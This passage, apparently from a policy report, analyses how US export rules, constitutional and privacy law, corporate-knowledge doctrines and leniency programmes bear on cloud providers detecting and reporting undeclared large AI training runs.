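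In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added checks on remote users to some chip export licences. The buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must list remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

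These conditions bind only companies that want such a licence, and the government may have trouble checking their answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as very difficult to verify how buyers inside China use chips, because they can redirect the chips after import and hide the real user behind a shell company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) confirmed that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere abroad. But genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the rules could keep using chips they already had. The guidance imposed no new check on people who rented those chips.

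### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the first American rule to make a general class of AI chip rentals depend on who the customer is. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the government collects comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

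The main provision, section 744.24, still regulates the chips' movement. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau decides applications case by case.

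A seller may not know of any Chinese customer when it ships the chips, so the rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre abroad begins to serve such a customer above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that this applies even to a firm that had no part in the original sale.

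The licence requirement depends on what a firm knows, and under export law a firm can know something without being certain of it. To stop firms from choosing not to find out, the bureau also expects "robust due diligence" from chip exporters and data centres. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. They must therefore look for a Chinese investor that owns 20% of a customer, although that stake alone doesn't make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese.

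### The threshold

"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 the sum is:

- TPP of one chip: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a cluster of about 330 reaches the limit. At 40% utilisation, that cluster performs about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers runs far smaller than those the 2024 proposals targeted. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, thinks it covers almost any AI data centre.

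The best-known rentals by Chinese companies were well above the limit. In addition to the INF Tech and ByteDance rentals, Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that Tencent contracted for 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese provider Datasection. If all the chips are B200s, the three rentals compare as follows.

| Customer | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
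| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, through Datasection | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, in Malaysia | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The threshold measures the capacity a customer can use, so a provider doesn't have to do the difficult work of determining whether the customer is training a model, serving one or leaving the chips idle. But this also means the government learns little about any particular training run.

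An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several of its buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits one company's connected campuses well, but it fits less well when a developer rents from unrelated firms and links the sites itself with occasional exchanges of data. For example, Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests that splitting a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 sites would raise the computation needed to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each site would then have about 710 H100s, or 11.2 million TPP, which is just below the limit. If the sites don't count as linked, no single provider would need a licence.

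It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest, which suggests that several small customers in one building might together exceed the threshold.

### Exemptions and gaps

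Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt. ByteDance uses them for TikTok, and much of the hardware that runs them can also train a language model. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is computing, or trust what the customer tells it. No other part of the rule gives a provider reason to check the computation itself.

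The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The exemption helps American hyperscalers building in Malaysia, but section 744.24 still applies if they then rent the chips to a Chinese company.

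Chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside the rule. The bureau's summary refers to overseas data centres, and Section 744.24 applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. None of these happens when a Chinese company rents 13,000 B200s in Texas. Hyperscalers have much of their capacity in the United States, so the rule covers a smaller share of their business than it does for an operator in Johor.

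### The deadline and the dispute over past rentals

A data centre that was already serving such customers on a significant scale before the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. If it continues without one after that, it will "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is to the operator's supply of new chips. The bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips, which gives a host country some reason to police its own data centres.

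The legality of the earlier rentals is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about them "significant but contestable". The operators can cite the 2009 opinion and its 2014 reaffirmation. Wiley likewise concludes that American export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access.

The government's best argument may rest on the earlier licence requirement, which the May 2026 guidance applied to chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If an operator buys servers only after signing up a single Chinese tenant, as Indosat reportedly did with INF Tech, an official could argue that the chips were for the tenant. But the tenant never took possession of them, and the older opinions treated rented computing as a service, so a court might rule either way. Until the question is settled, an operator that applies for a licence has to describe a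 rental that the government may regard as a past violation.

### Early effects

Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had faced delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders, though none had reportedly fallen through. Banks have begun to ask for export-control clauses before they lend, so some operators now answer questions about their tenants from creditors as well as officials.

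SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Much of that business could return if the bureau grants licences. The underlying article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), describes suppliers and investors as holding back from anything connected with China. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the curbs threaten Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year.

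Landlords have become more careful too. DayOne, which owns data centres in Malaysia, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts, enough to power roughly 8,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. DayOne told its lenders about the decision. The new rule and the blacklisting of Megaspeed came within days of each other, but the blacklisting probably mattered more here, because a blacklisted tenant is a risk to any landlord that wants American hardware.

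The visible response so far has been to drop or delay suspect customers. An operator can satisfy the rule by ending a contract, and nothing in the bureau's description requires it to explain why. An authority trying to find a hidden training run may therefore never learn the customer's name.

### Duties outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP in training, or of learning that it will. The cloud firm has no matching duty to report its customer. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might never apply to a secret model meant for use elsewhere.

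Other European laws bind cloud firms for different purposes. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires them to give warning of a significant security incident within 24 hours. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must tell the police. The same Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store. A provider might have to report a customer that was building a weapon, but it wouldn't have to report a training run just because it was oversized.

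Chinese law gives the state more access to what providers know. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to help the police and security services. Large Chinese cloud firms also verify customers' real names. The rules on generative AI require registration and security assessments, but these duties fall on whoever offers an AI service to the public. None of these laws appears to set a FLOP threshold above which a cloud firm must report training. Under an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues, Beijing could probably find out about a training run on a Chinese cloud by asking the provider, but other governments would have to trust Beijing to share the answer.

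In July 2025, Malaysia, which hosts many of the disputed chips, began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship American AI chips. The rule covers only physical shipments, so a foreign company doesn't need a permit to log in to a server in Johor.

### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear authority to regulate some remote use of controlled technology as it regulates exports. According to Introl, the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. In mid-November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they expected it or something similar to advance. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

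The Act could close the gap for chips in American data centres, because it applies to a foreign user's access whether or not a chip is shipped. It would also give the licensing of remote access a stronger legal basis than a reinterpretation of the bureau's existing powers. A licence would still determine only which foreigners may use the chips, and an American developer needs no export licence to use chips at home.

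The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would impose something closer to a duty to report. A licensed exporter would have to tell the bureau promptly if it received credible information that chips had moved to a place or user other than the one named in the licence. If Congress extended that duty from the location of chips to their use, a cloud firm would have to report a customer whose work contradicted its declaration.

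### Could the government make providers monitor their customers?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrain a private company acting for its own reasons, but it can apply to one that searches as the government's agent. Opponents of compulsory monitoring can cite *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug and alcohol tests of railway workers. Some of the tests were optional for the railways, but the Supreme Court still treated them as government searches because the regulations strongly encouraged them and gave the government access to the results. On that reasoning, if a law made Amazon inspect its customers' code for signs of secret training, the inspections would be government searches without a warrant.

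In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld laws that made banks keep records and report large transactions. Two years later it held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their banks keep. A cloud provider's logs of chip-hours, payments and power use are likewise its own business records. In 2018 the court made an exception for records of a mobile phone's movements because these reveal so much about a person's life, but a company's electricity use reveals much less.

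The law on child sexual abuse images offers another model. American online services must report such images when they learn of them, but the statute expressly doesn't require them to search. For that reason, courts have generally treated the services' own scanning as a private search. A similar law for computing could require a provider to report any undeclared training run it knows about, but let it decide how hard to look. The weakness of such a law is that a provider could avoid having to report by choosing not to look.

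*Skinner* also partly helps the government, because the court went on to uphold the tests as reasonable on grounds of railway safety. A court might accept a limited check on very large clusters on similar grounds. Even if a search were illegal, the usual remedy is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, which wouldn't restart a training run that inspectors had already stopped. The objection is therefore strongest against compulsory inspection of code and data, and weak against a duty to count chip-hours and compare customers with a register.

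The Stored Communications Act of 1986, a privacy statute, may be a more immediate obstacle to a provider that wants to come forward. It bars firms that offer computer processing to the public from volunteering customer records to an American government agency. The act makes exceptions for consent, for protecting the provider's rights or property, and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A cloud firm could write consent into its contracts. Otherwise, its lawyers might well tell it to wait for a subpoena, unless Congress passed a law requiring it to report.

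### A hidden run under today's rules

Suppose that five customers each hide a training run that a future agreement would require them to declare, and that their providers follow current American law.

| Customer and rental | What the provider must check | What it must tell the government |
|---|---|---|
| American lab, 13,000 B200s in Texas | Sanctions lists | Nothing |
| Chinese-owned firm, 13,000 B200s in Texas | Sanctions lists, and any known weapons or military-intelligence use | Apparently nothing |
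| French firm, 1,300 B200s in Malaysia | Sanctions lists, and whether the customer has a Chinese parent | Nothing about the rental |
| Chinese-owned firm, 300 B200s in Malaysia | The same, and whether its use stays below 12 million TPP | Nothing about the rental |
| Chinese-owned firm, 1,300 B200s in Malaysia | The same, and whether an exemption applies | A licence application, if it wants to serve the customer |

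Only the last provider has to contact the government about its customer, and it does so to apply for a licence. The application covers the customer's parent company and the capacity of the chips. If the bureau grants the licence, the customer can train for months without anyone checking its work against a declaration, because no register of declarations exists.

The American lab is the hardest case, because its provider might know everything about the run and could still say nothing without breaking any of these rules. A leniency programme would offer little, because the provider has committed no offence.

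## When does a cloud firm become a knowing participant?

If Congress made it a crime to train a model above some limit without declaring it, a developer that did so would be guilty. Whether its cloud provider was also guilty would depend largely on what the provider's staff knew, suspected or deliberately avoided finding out. American courts have developed tests for this in cases about banks, internet companies and a manufacturer of deep fryers.

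### From carelessness to conspiracy

The law grades states of mind roughly as follows, from least to most blameworthy.

| State of mind | What it means | Example at a cloud firm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm should have seen a risk but didn't | Nobody asks why a company with no products needs 1,300 B200s |
| Recklessness | It knows of a substantial, unjustified risk and goes ahead | A manager notes that a job may be undeclared training and renews the contract |
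| Wilful blindness | It believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it | The manager tells engineers to stop measuring that customer's cluster |
| Knowledge | It is aware of the fact | The customer admits that it filed no declaration |
| Agreement | It joins a plan to break the law | The manager agrees to record the job as inference |

Conspiracy requires an agreement, and a supplier doesn't usually make one just by selling to a customer it knows to be a criminal. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who supplied sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had for years sold a doctor far more morphine than a medical practice could use. The court distinguished restricted goods from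 ordinary ones, and thought that large, continuing sales of a restricted drug could be evidence of an agreement. Renting out thousands of export-controlled chips for months looks more like selling the morphine than selling the sugar, at least outside the United States.

American export rules treat "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge", which they define as certainty about a fact or "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. In ordinary English, "reason to know" could also describe a careless firm that should have worked out the truth, but a firm that never noticed anything wrong falls outside the rules' definition. The rules have used this standard since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, and American law on foreign bribery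 has used a similar one since 1988. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing "high probability" with a "reasonable person" standard, which would have brought careless firms closer to liability, but the older wording has survived.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how suspicion can become knowledge. Without warning signs, or "red flags", an exporter may generally rely on what the customer tells it. One example of a red flag is a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. An exporter that sees a red flag has to ask questions, and if the answers don't explain the order, it should refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS. If it goes ahead anyway, it risks a finding that it knew. BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing what the product is for, and usually treats such a policy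 as a reason for a heavier penalty.

The general test for wilful blindness comes from the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the appearance of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the fryer carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer that it had copied SEB's product. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers for the American market.

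By eight votes to one, the court held that Pentalpha could be liable as if it had known of the patent. A wilfully blind defendant must:

1. believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The justices rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too weak. A cloud provider probably meets the second condition if it switches off its measurements for one suspicious customer, but probably doesn't if it never installed them, even if not knowing benefits it.

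Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge and that Congress should decide whether to punish the two alike. He pointed out that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* noted that the wilful blindness test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. It would therefore probably apply to a crime of knowingly hosting an undeclared training run.

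### The Bank of New England

These tests describe one person's state of mind, but a cloud firm may have thousands of employees. Export Law Blog pointed out that the export rules don't define when a company knows something, although under the bureau's guidance an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. The best-known American case on this question is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

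In the mid-1980s, American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. James McDonough, a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch, withdrew large sums several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed one teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The teller gave him the total, always more than $10,000, in a single bundle. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

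Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two head tellers. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge, and the jury acquitted McDonough and the tellers but convicted the bank on 31 counts. The appeals court treated each count as a separate felony carrying a fine of up to $500,000, so the bank could have owed $15.5 million, though its actual fine was far lower.

The bank objected to the judge's instruction to the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank complained that this would mean convicting it for poor internal communication. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide up their work and shouldn't escape liability just because no one combined what different employees knew.

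A conviction required wilfulness as well as pooled knowledge. The jury could find wilfulness if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff thought he might be a bookmaker and suspected him of splitting his withdrawals to avoid the reporting rule. A bank memo of May 1983 had told branch managers and head tellers to add up a customer's transactions over the day.

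The bank's later conduct also counted against it. On August 7, 1984, it learned that McDonough was under investigation, and investigators told the branch that his withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report his July 31 withdrawal on time, but did not.

The head tellers knew about both McDonough's cheques and the rule, so the jury might have convicted without combining what different employees knew, although the decision is often remembered as relying on that combination. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar jury instruction in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because it would have let the jury find that the company knew its claims were false when no individual did.

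A cloud firm divides up its work in much the same way as a bank. Suppose a customer rents 13,000 B200s and each team knows one thing:

- Sales staff know that the customer described the work as serving a finished chatbot.
- Billing staff know that it has used nearly all the chips for 100 days.
- Engineers know that the power readings look like training.
- Compliance staff know that the official register lists no such run.

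Under the Boston court's reasoning, the firm knows it is hosting a large, undeclared training run, even if no employee does. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the firm acted wilfully. Useful evidence might be that the firm gave its engineers no way to report when their measurements didn't match what a customer said it was doing, or that it ignored an investigator's question.

If the compliance staff never looked at the register, though, pooling the teams' knowledge doesn't help the prosecutor much, because none of the other three teams knows that the customer failed to declare the run. The prosecutor would then have to show that the firm thought it highly probable that the run was undeclared and deliberately avoided checking.

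### Ordinary service to a wrongdoer

The Bank of New England was guilty of breaking its own duty to report. American cloud firms have no general duty to report training runs, so a prosecutor or plaintiff would usually have to show that the provider helped the customer break the law. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make this hard to prove when the help is an ordinary service.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a person killed by an ISIS member at a nightclub in Turkey sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a law that makes people who knowingly give substantial assistance to terrorism liable for damages. ISIS had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family argued that the companies knew this. The court ruled unanimously for the companies, as Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reported. The court interpreted "aids and abets"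 to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

*Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, reports that the companies did not meet that standard by doing little to keep ISIS off their platforms. The ruling matters to many other businesses because plaintiffs have brought similar claims against banks, drug companies, energy firms and contractors, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) pointed out.

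In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, the provider had much more specific warnings. Cox provides internet service to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

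The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way (opinion published by FindLaw). The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* describes the ruling as limiting contributory infringement to those two theories.

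Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept broader liability for aiding and abetting. Under that approach, a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, can be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot. Cox wasn't in that position because it knew which connection people had used but not who had used it. It knew even less about the customers of smaller internet companies that bought connections from it.

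A provider with a large AI cluster is closer to the person with the gun. It deals closely with one customer and can cut off the work at any time. If it also knows that the customer is breaking the law, Sotomayor's objection about missing information mostly no longer applies. Thomas's test would still favour the provider, since a cluster has many lawful uses and renting it out doesn't encourage secret training.

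But Thomas was interpreting copyright law, which has no express provision on helping an infringer. Federal criminal law has a general provision on aiding a crime, and Congress could also impose a direct duty on cloud firms. If a law against undeclared training didn't mention providers, lawyers could argue for years about which of these precedents applied.

### The short life of red flag 28

The American government once warned cloud firms directly that they could be aiding and abetting. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added a 28th red flag to the bureau's list. It applied when a provider rented out computers to help train certain advanced models for a company based outside a group of close allies. These were the models whose weights the rule also placed under export control, roughly those that were unpublished and trained with more than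 10^26 operations.

The bureau reasoned that a customer could easily send a finished model abroad over the internet. If the customer did so without a required licence, the provider would "have aided and abetted in a violation". The provider was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for the licence or tell the customer to get one.

The warning was narrow because the possible offence was exporting the weights. A foreign customer could train a model in Texas and leave it there without breaking the rule. The bureau also based the warning on a "substantial risk" of a violation, which is closer to recklessness than to the conscious participation that *Taamneh* requires. The warning would have been more useful as a red flag, because a provider that ignored it would have found it harder to deny knowledge later.

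The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access then abolished the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster reported. Red flag 28 depended on that category, so it no longer applies to anything.

### The reward for not looking

A firm liable only for what it knows can protect itself by knowing less. Banking regulators created this incentive in 1987, when they told institutions to combine a customer's cash transactions over a day, but only if the institution knew they belonged together. FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, assured brokers in a notice that they didn't need to adopt new systems to find such transactions. As a result, a broker with a good system had more to report than a broker with none.

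For cloud firms, the obvious alternative is strict liability, under which the provider pays for any undeclared run on its machines, whether or not it knew about the run. This gives the provider a reason to screen customers, but also a reason to keep quiet about any run it finds. Suppose the fine is $500 million and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the run by themselves. Reporting the run costs the provider $500 million, while silence costs it $50 million on average, so it would do better to end the contract quietly.

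The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified a further problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). She was writing about crimes by a company's own employees. Monitoring deters some of these crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest, for which the company must pay. Strict liability can therefore lead a company to monitor less. The same could happen with a cloud firm's customers, as in this invented example:

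| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a customer hides a run there | 4% | 1% |
| Chance that the authorities learn of it | 10% | 60% |
| Average yearly cost of a $500 million fine | $2 million | $3 million |
| The same, with 80% off for firms that monitor and report | $2 million | $0.6 million |

Monitoring prevents three quarters of the hidden runs but raises the provider's expected fines by 50%. With the discount, monitoring saves the provider $1.4 million a year, not counting the cost of monitoring.

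Arlen considered a discount of this kind, and also considered making a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. A cloud firm might have to identify large customers, keep records of chip-hours and check the register, and would not be liable for a run it missed despite taking these steps. The firm would then not be penalized for monitoring, but a regulator would have to decide which precautions are good enough. A third remedy was to bar prosecutors from using information from a company's own monitoring against it. They could still use a provider's power readings against the developer, but this protection might make it harder to prosecute a provider that had been helping the developer all along.

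Arlen and fellow legal scholar Reinier Kraakman later argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) for combining these approaches, with separate penalties for failing to monitor, report or cooperate. This would suit cloud firms better than a single fine, because a provider that had neglected its monitoring would still have a reason to report a training run it later discovered.

Kraakman had earlier considered when the law should make one business responsible for stopping another's wrongdoing. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he looked at parties such as lawyers and accountants, who can often block an offence by refusing their services. He thought that making them liable was worthwhile under four conditions, which cloud firms meet to different degrees:

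- Penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter enough. This is plausible for a developer that expects great power or profit from a secret model, or has a government behind it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse. A contract worth $190 million or more gives a provider a strong reason to accept.
- They can stop the offence reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier. This is fairly likely for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which perhaps a dozen firms can host, but much less so for one of 10^25.
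- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost. Counting chip-hours is cheap, but finding an undeclared run also requires a register.

Kraakman distinguished refusing a customer from reporting one. The difference matters here because a developer that is refused can save its half-trained model and move to another provider. It may need only one corrupt or careless provider, so a law that makes honest providers refuse such customers but not report them could send secret runs to the firms least likely to report them.

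### Four customers

Suppose a future law forbids providers from knowingly hosting an undeclared run, lets them consult the register, and otherwise leaves the current tests in place.

Suppose a well-known AI laboratory reserves 13,000 B200s, and the provider's engineers help to set up the training. The provider already knows everything except whether the laboratory has declared the run. If it checks the register, finds no declaration and continues after the deadline for declaring has passed, it is participating knowingly. If it forgets to check, it is negligent. If a manager suspects that the run is undeclared and orders the compliance staff not to look, the firm is probably wilfully blind. A prosecutor would want further evidence to prove a conspiracy, such as invoices that the two companies had agreed to falsify.

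Suppose a front company poses as a drug-design business and rents 1,300 B200s, with genuine documents and a believable source of money. The provider can rely on what it has been told and is at worst negligent. But months later, its engineers notice that the chips are training one very large language model, which a drug designer would have little use for. If the provider accepts a feeble explanation for this red flag and keeps renting out the chips, a jury could find that it was aware of a high probability of an offence.

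A provider has a good defence when a developer spreads its training across many small accounts. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), which the First Circuit distinguished in the Bank of New England case, a customer bought nine cheques totalling $75,000 on nine separate days. The bank committed no crime by failing to report them, because it didn't know that he was dividing up the money. Likewise, if no employee knows that 200 accounts belong to one developer, there is no knowledge to pool. It is less clear what a court would do if the firm's software had linked the accounts but nobody had read the result. Once a fraud team has read it, the firm has the knowledge. Congress later made it a crime for customers, too, to divide up cash transactions to avoid reports, and prosecutors used that law against two depositors in *United States v. Aversa*. A law on training runs could likewise make compute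 structuring a crime for the developer.

Finally, a reseller offers to rent 1,300 B200s on condition that the provider never asks who will use them. A provider that accepts has deliberately avoided learning who the users are, which is strong evidence for the second part of the *Global-Tech* test. The bureau's guidance treats an uncertain end user as a red flag when a distributor orders advanced chips. But the prosecutor must also prove that the provider thought an undeclared training run highly probable, and resellers have innocent reasons for secrecy, such as fear that the provider will poach their clients. The case against the provider is much stronger if the provider's own traffic records contradict what the reseller says about its clients. The reseller would find it harder to plead ignorance, since it chose the client and wrote the condition.

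## How do leniency programmes get participants to confess, and do they work?

A cloud firm that knowingly hosts an undeclared training run would incriminate itself by reporting it, just as a member of a price-fixing cartel would without a leniency programme. The United States began its cartel leniency programme in 1978 and gave it its modern form in 1993. The OECD reports in *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights* that 61 of the 66 jurisdictions it tracks have leniency programmes.

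### The American rules

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department runs the American programme under rules in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. A company goes through these stages:

1. Its lawyer asks for a marker, which holds its place in the queue. The lawyer must name the company and the industry and describe the conduct in general terms. No other member of the conspiracy can get a marker while this one lasts.
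2. The company investigates itself and gives the Division documents and witnesses.
3. Once it has shown that it can meet the conditions, it receives a conditional promise that the Division won't prosecute.
4. It normally receives the final letter after the Division has finished prosecuting everyone else.

A company can ask for a marker before it has proof of a crime. In his 2020 speech *A Matter of Trust*, Powers, then a senior official of the Division, said that evidence of a possible violation, such as messages to a competitor, was enough.

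"Type A" leniency is for a company that reports before the Division has opened an investigation or heard about the conspiracy from anyone else. "Type B" is available later, as long as the Division lacks evidence likely to convict the applicant and thinks leniency would be fair to others. Both types require the company to report promptly once it discovers the offence, cooperate fully, try to compensate the victims and improve its compliance programme. It must not have coerced anyone into taking part and must clearly not have been the leader or originator.

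The American contribution to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) explains that the duty to report promptly begins when someone with authority over the company's legal affairs learns of the misconduct. The company doesn't have to leave the conspiracy at once, so investigators can collect evidence while the crime continues.

Only one company per conspiracy can qualify for leniency. If later confessors got the same terms, each member could safely wait to see whether anyone else confessed. Powers said that companies had missed leniency by days or even hours. Latecomers can get a smaller fine by cooperating, but not immunity.

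Powers gave the example of a cartel in packaged seafood. StarKist pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $100 million. Bumble Bee's fine was $25 million because it couldn't pay more. Prosecutors charged four executives of the two companies. Three pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the fourth. With leniency, either company would have paid no fine and its staff would not have been prosecuted.

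A Type A company's current directors, officers and employees share its immunity if they cooperate. Under Type B, the Division decides whether to protect them. Executives who might go to prison therefore have a personal reason to want the company to confess early. An individual can also apply alone, before any investigation has begun.

Leniency doesn't cancel the victims' claims for damages. Members of an American cartel ordinarily owe three times the harm, and a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Under a 2004 law, a leniency applicant that helps the victims with their case pays only for the actual harm.

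A company that is too late to get leniency for one cartel can still get it for a second cartel by reporting that one. The Division then also reduces the company's fine for the first, an arrangement called "leniency plus". About half of the Division's criminal cases came out of investigations of other markets, as the lawyer Tara Reinhart reported in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand* (2019).

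### How the European Union differs

The European Commission also waives the first applicant's entire fine, but it gives later applicants discounts within fixed ranges: 30–50% for the second company to bring valuable new evidence, 20–30% for the third, and up to 20% for any others. The Commission can fine companies but can't imprison anyone, although some member states can. Unlike the American rules, the Commission's rules allow a cartel's ringleader to receive immunity if it didn't coerce the others.

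Victims in Europe recover their actual losses, while American damages are tripled. According to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the OECD, a company with immunity has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers, unless the other cartel members can't pay the remaining victims. European law also bars courts from ordering the disclosure of leniency statements to people suing for damages.

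The economists Evgenia Motchenkova and Giancarlo Spagnolo compared the two systems for Competition Policy International. They concluded that the Commission gets more evidence because several companies confess, but in exchange for lower fines and much lower expected damages. They judged the American system better at deterring cartels.

### Silence or confession

Each member compares the cost of confessing with the risk of staying silent. Suppose a member expects the following:

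- a fine of $100 million if the authority convicts it
- $20 million in damages if it confesses first, or $60 million if it is convicted
- $30 million in further profit if the cartel survives

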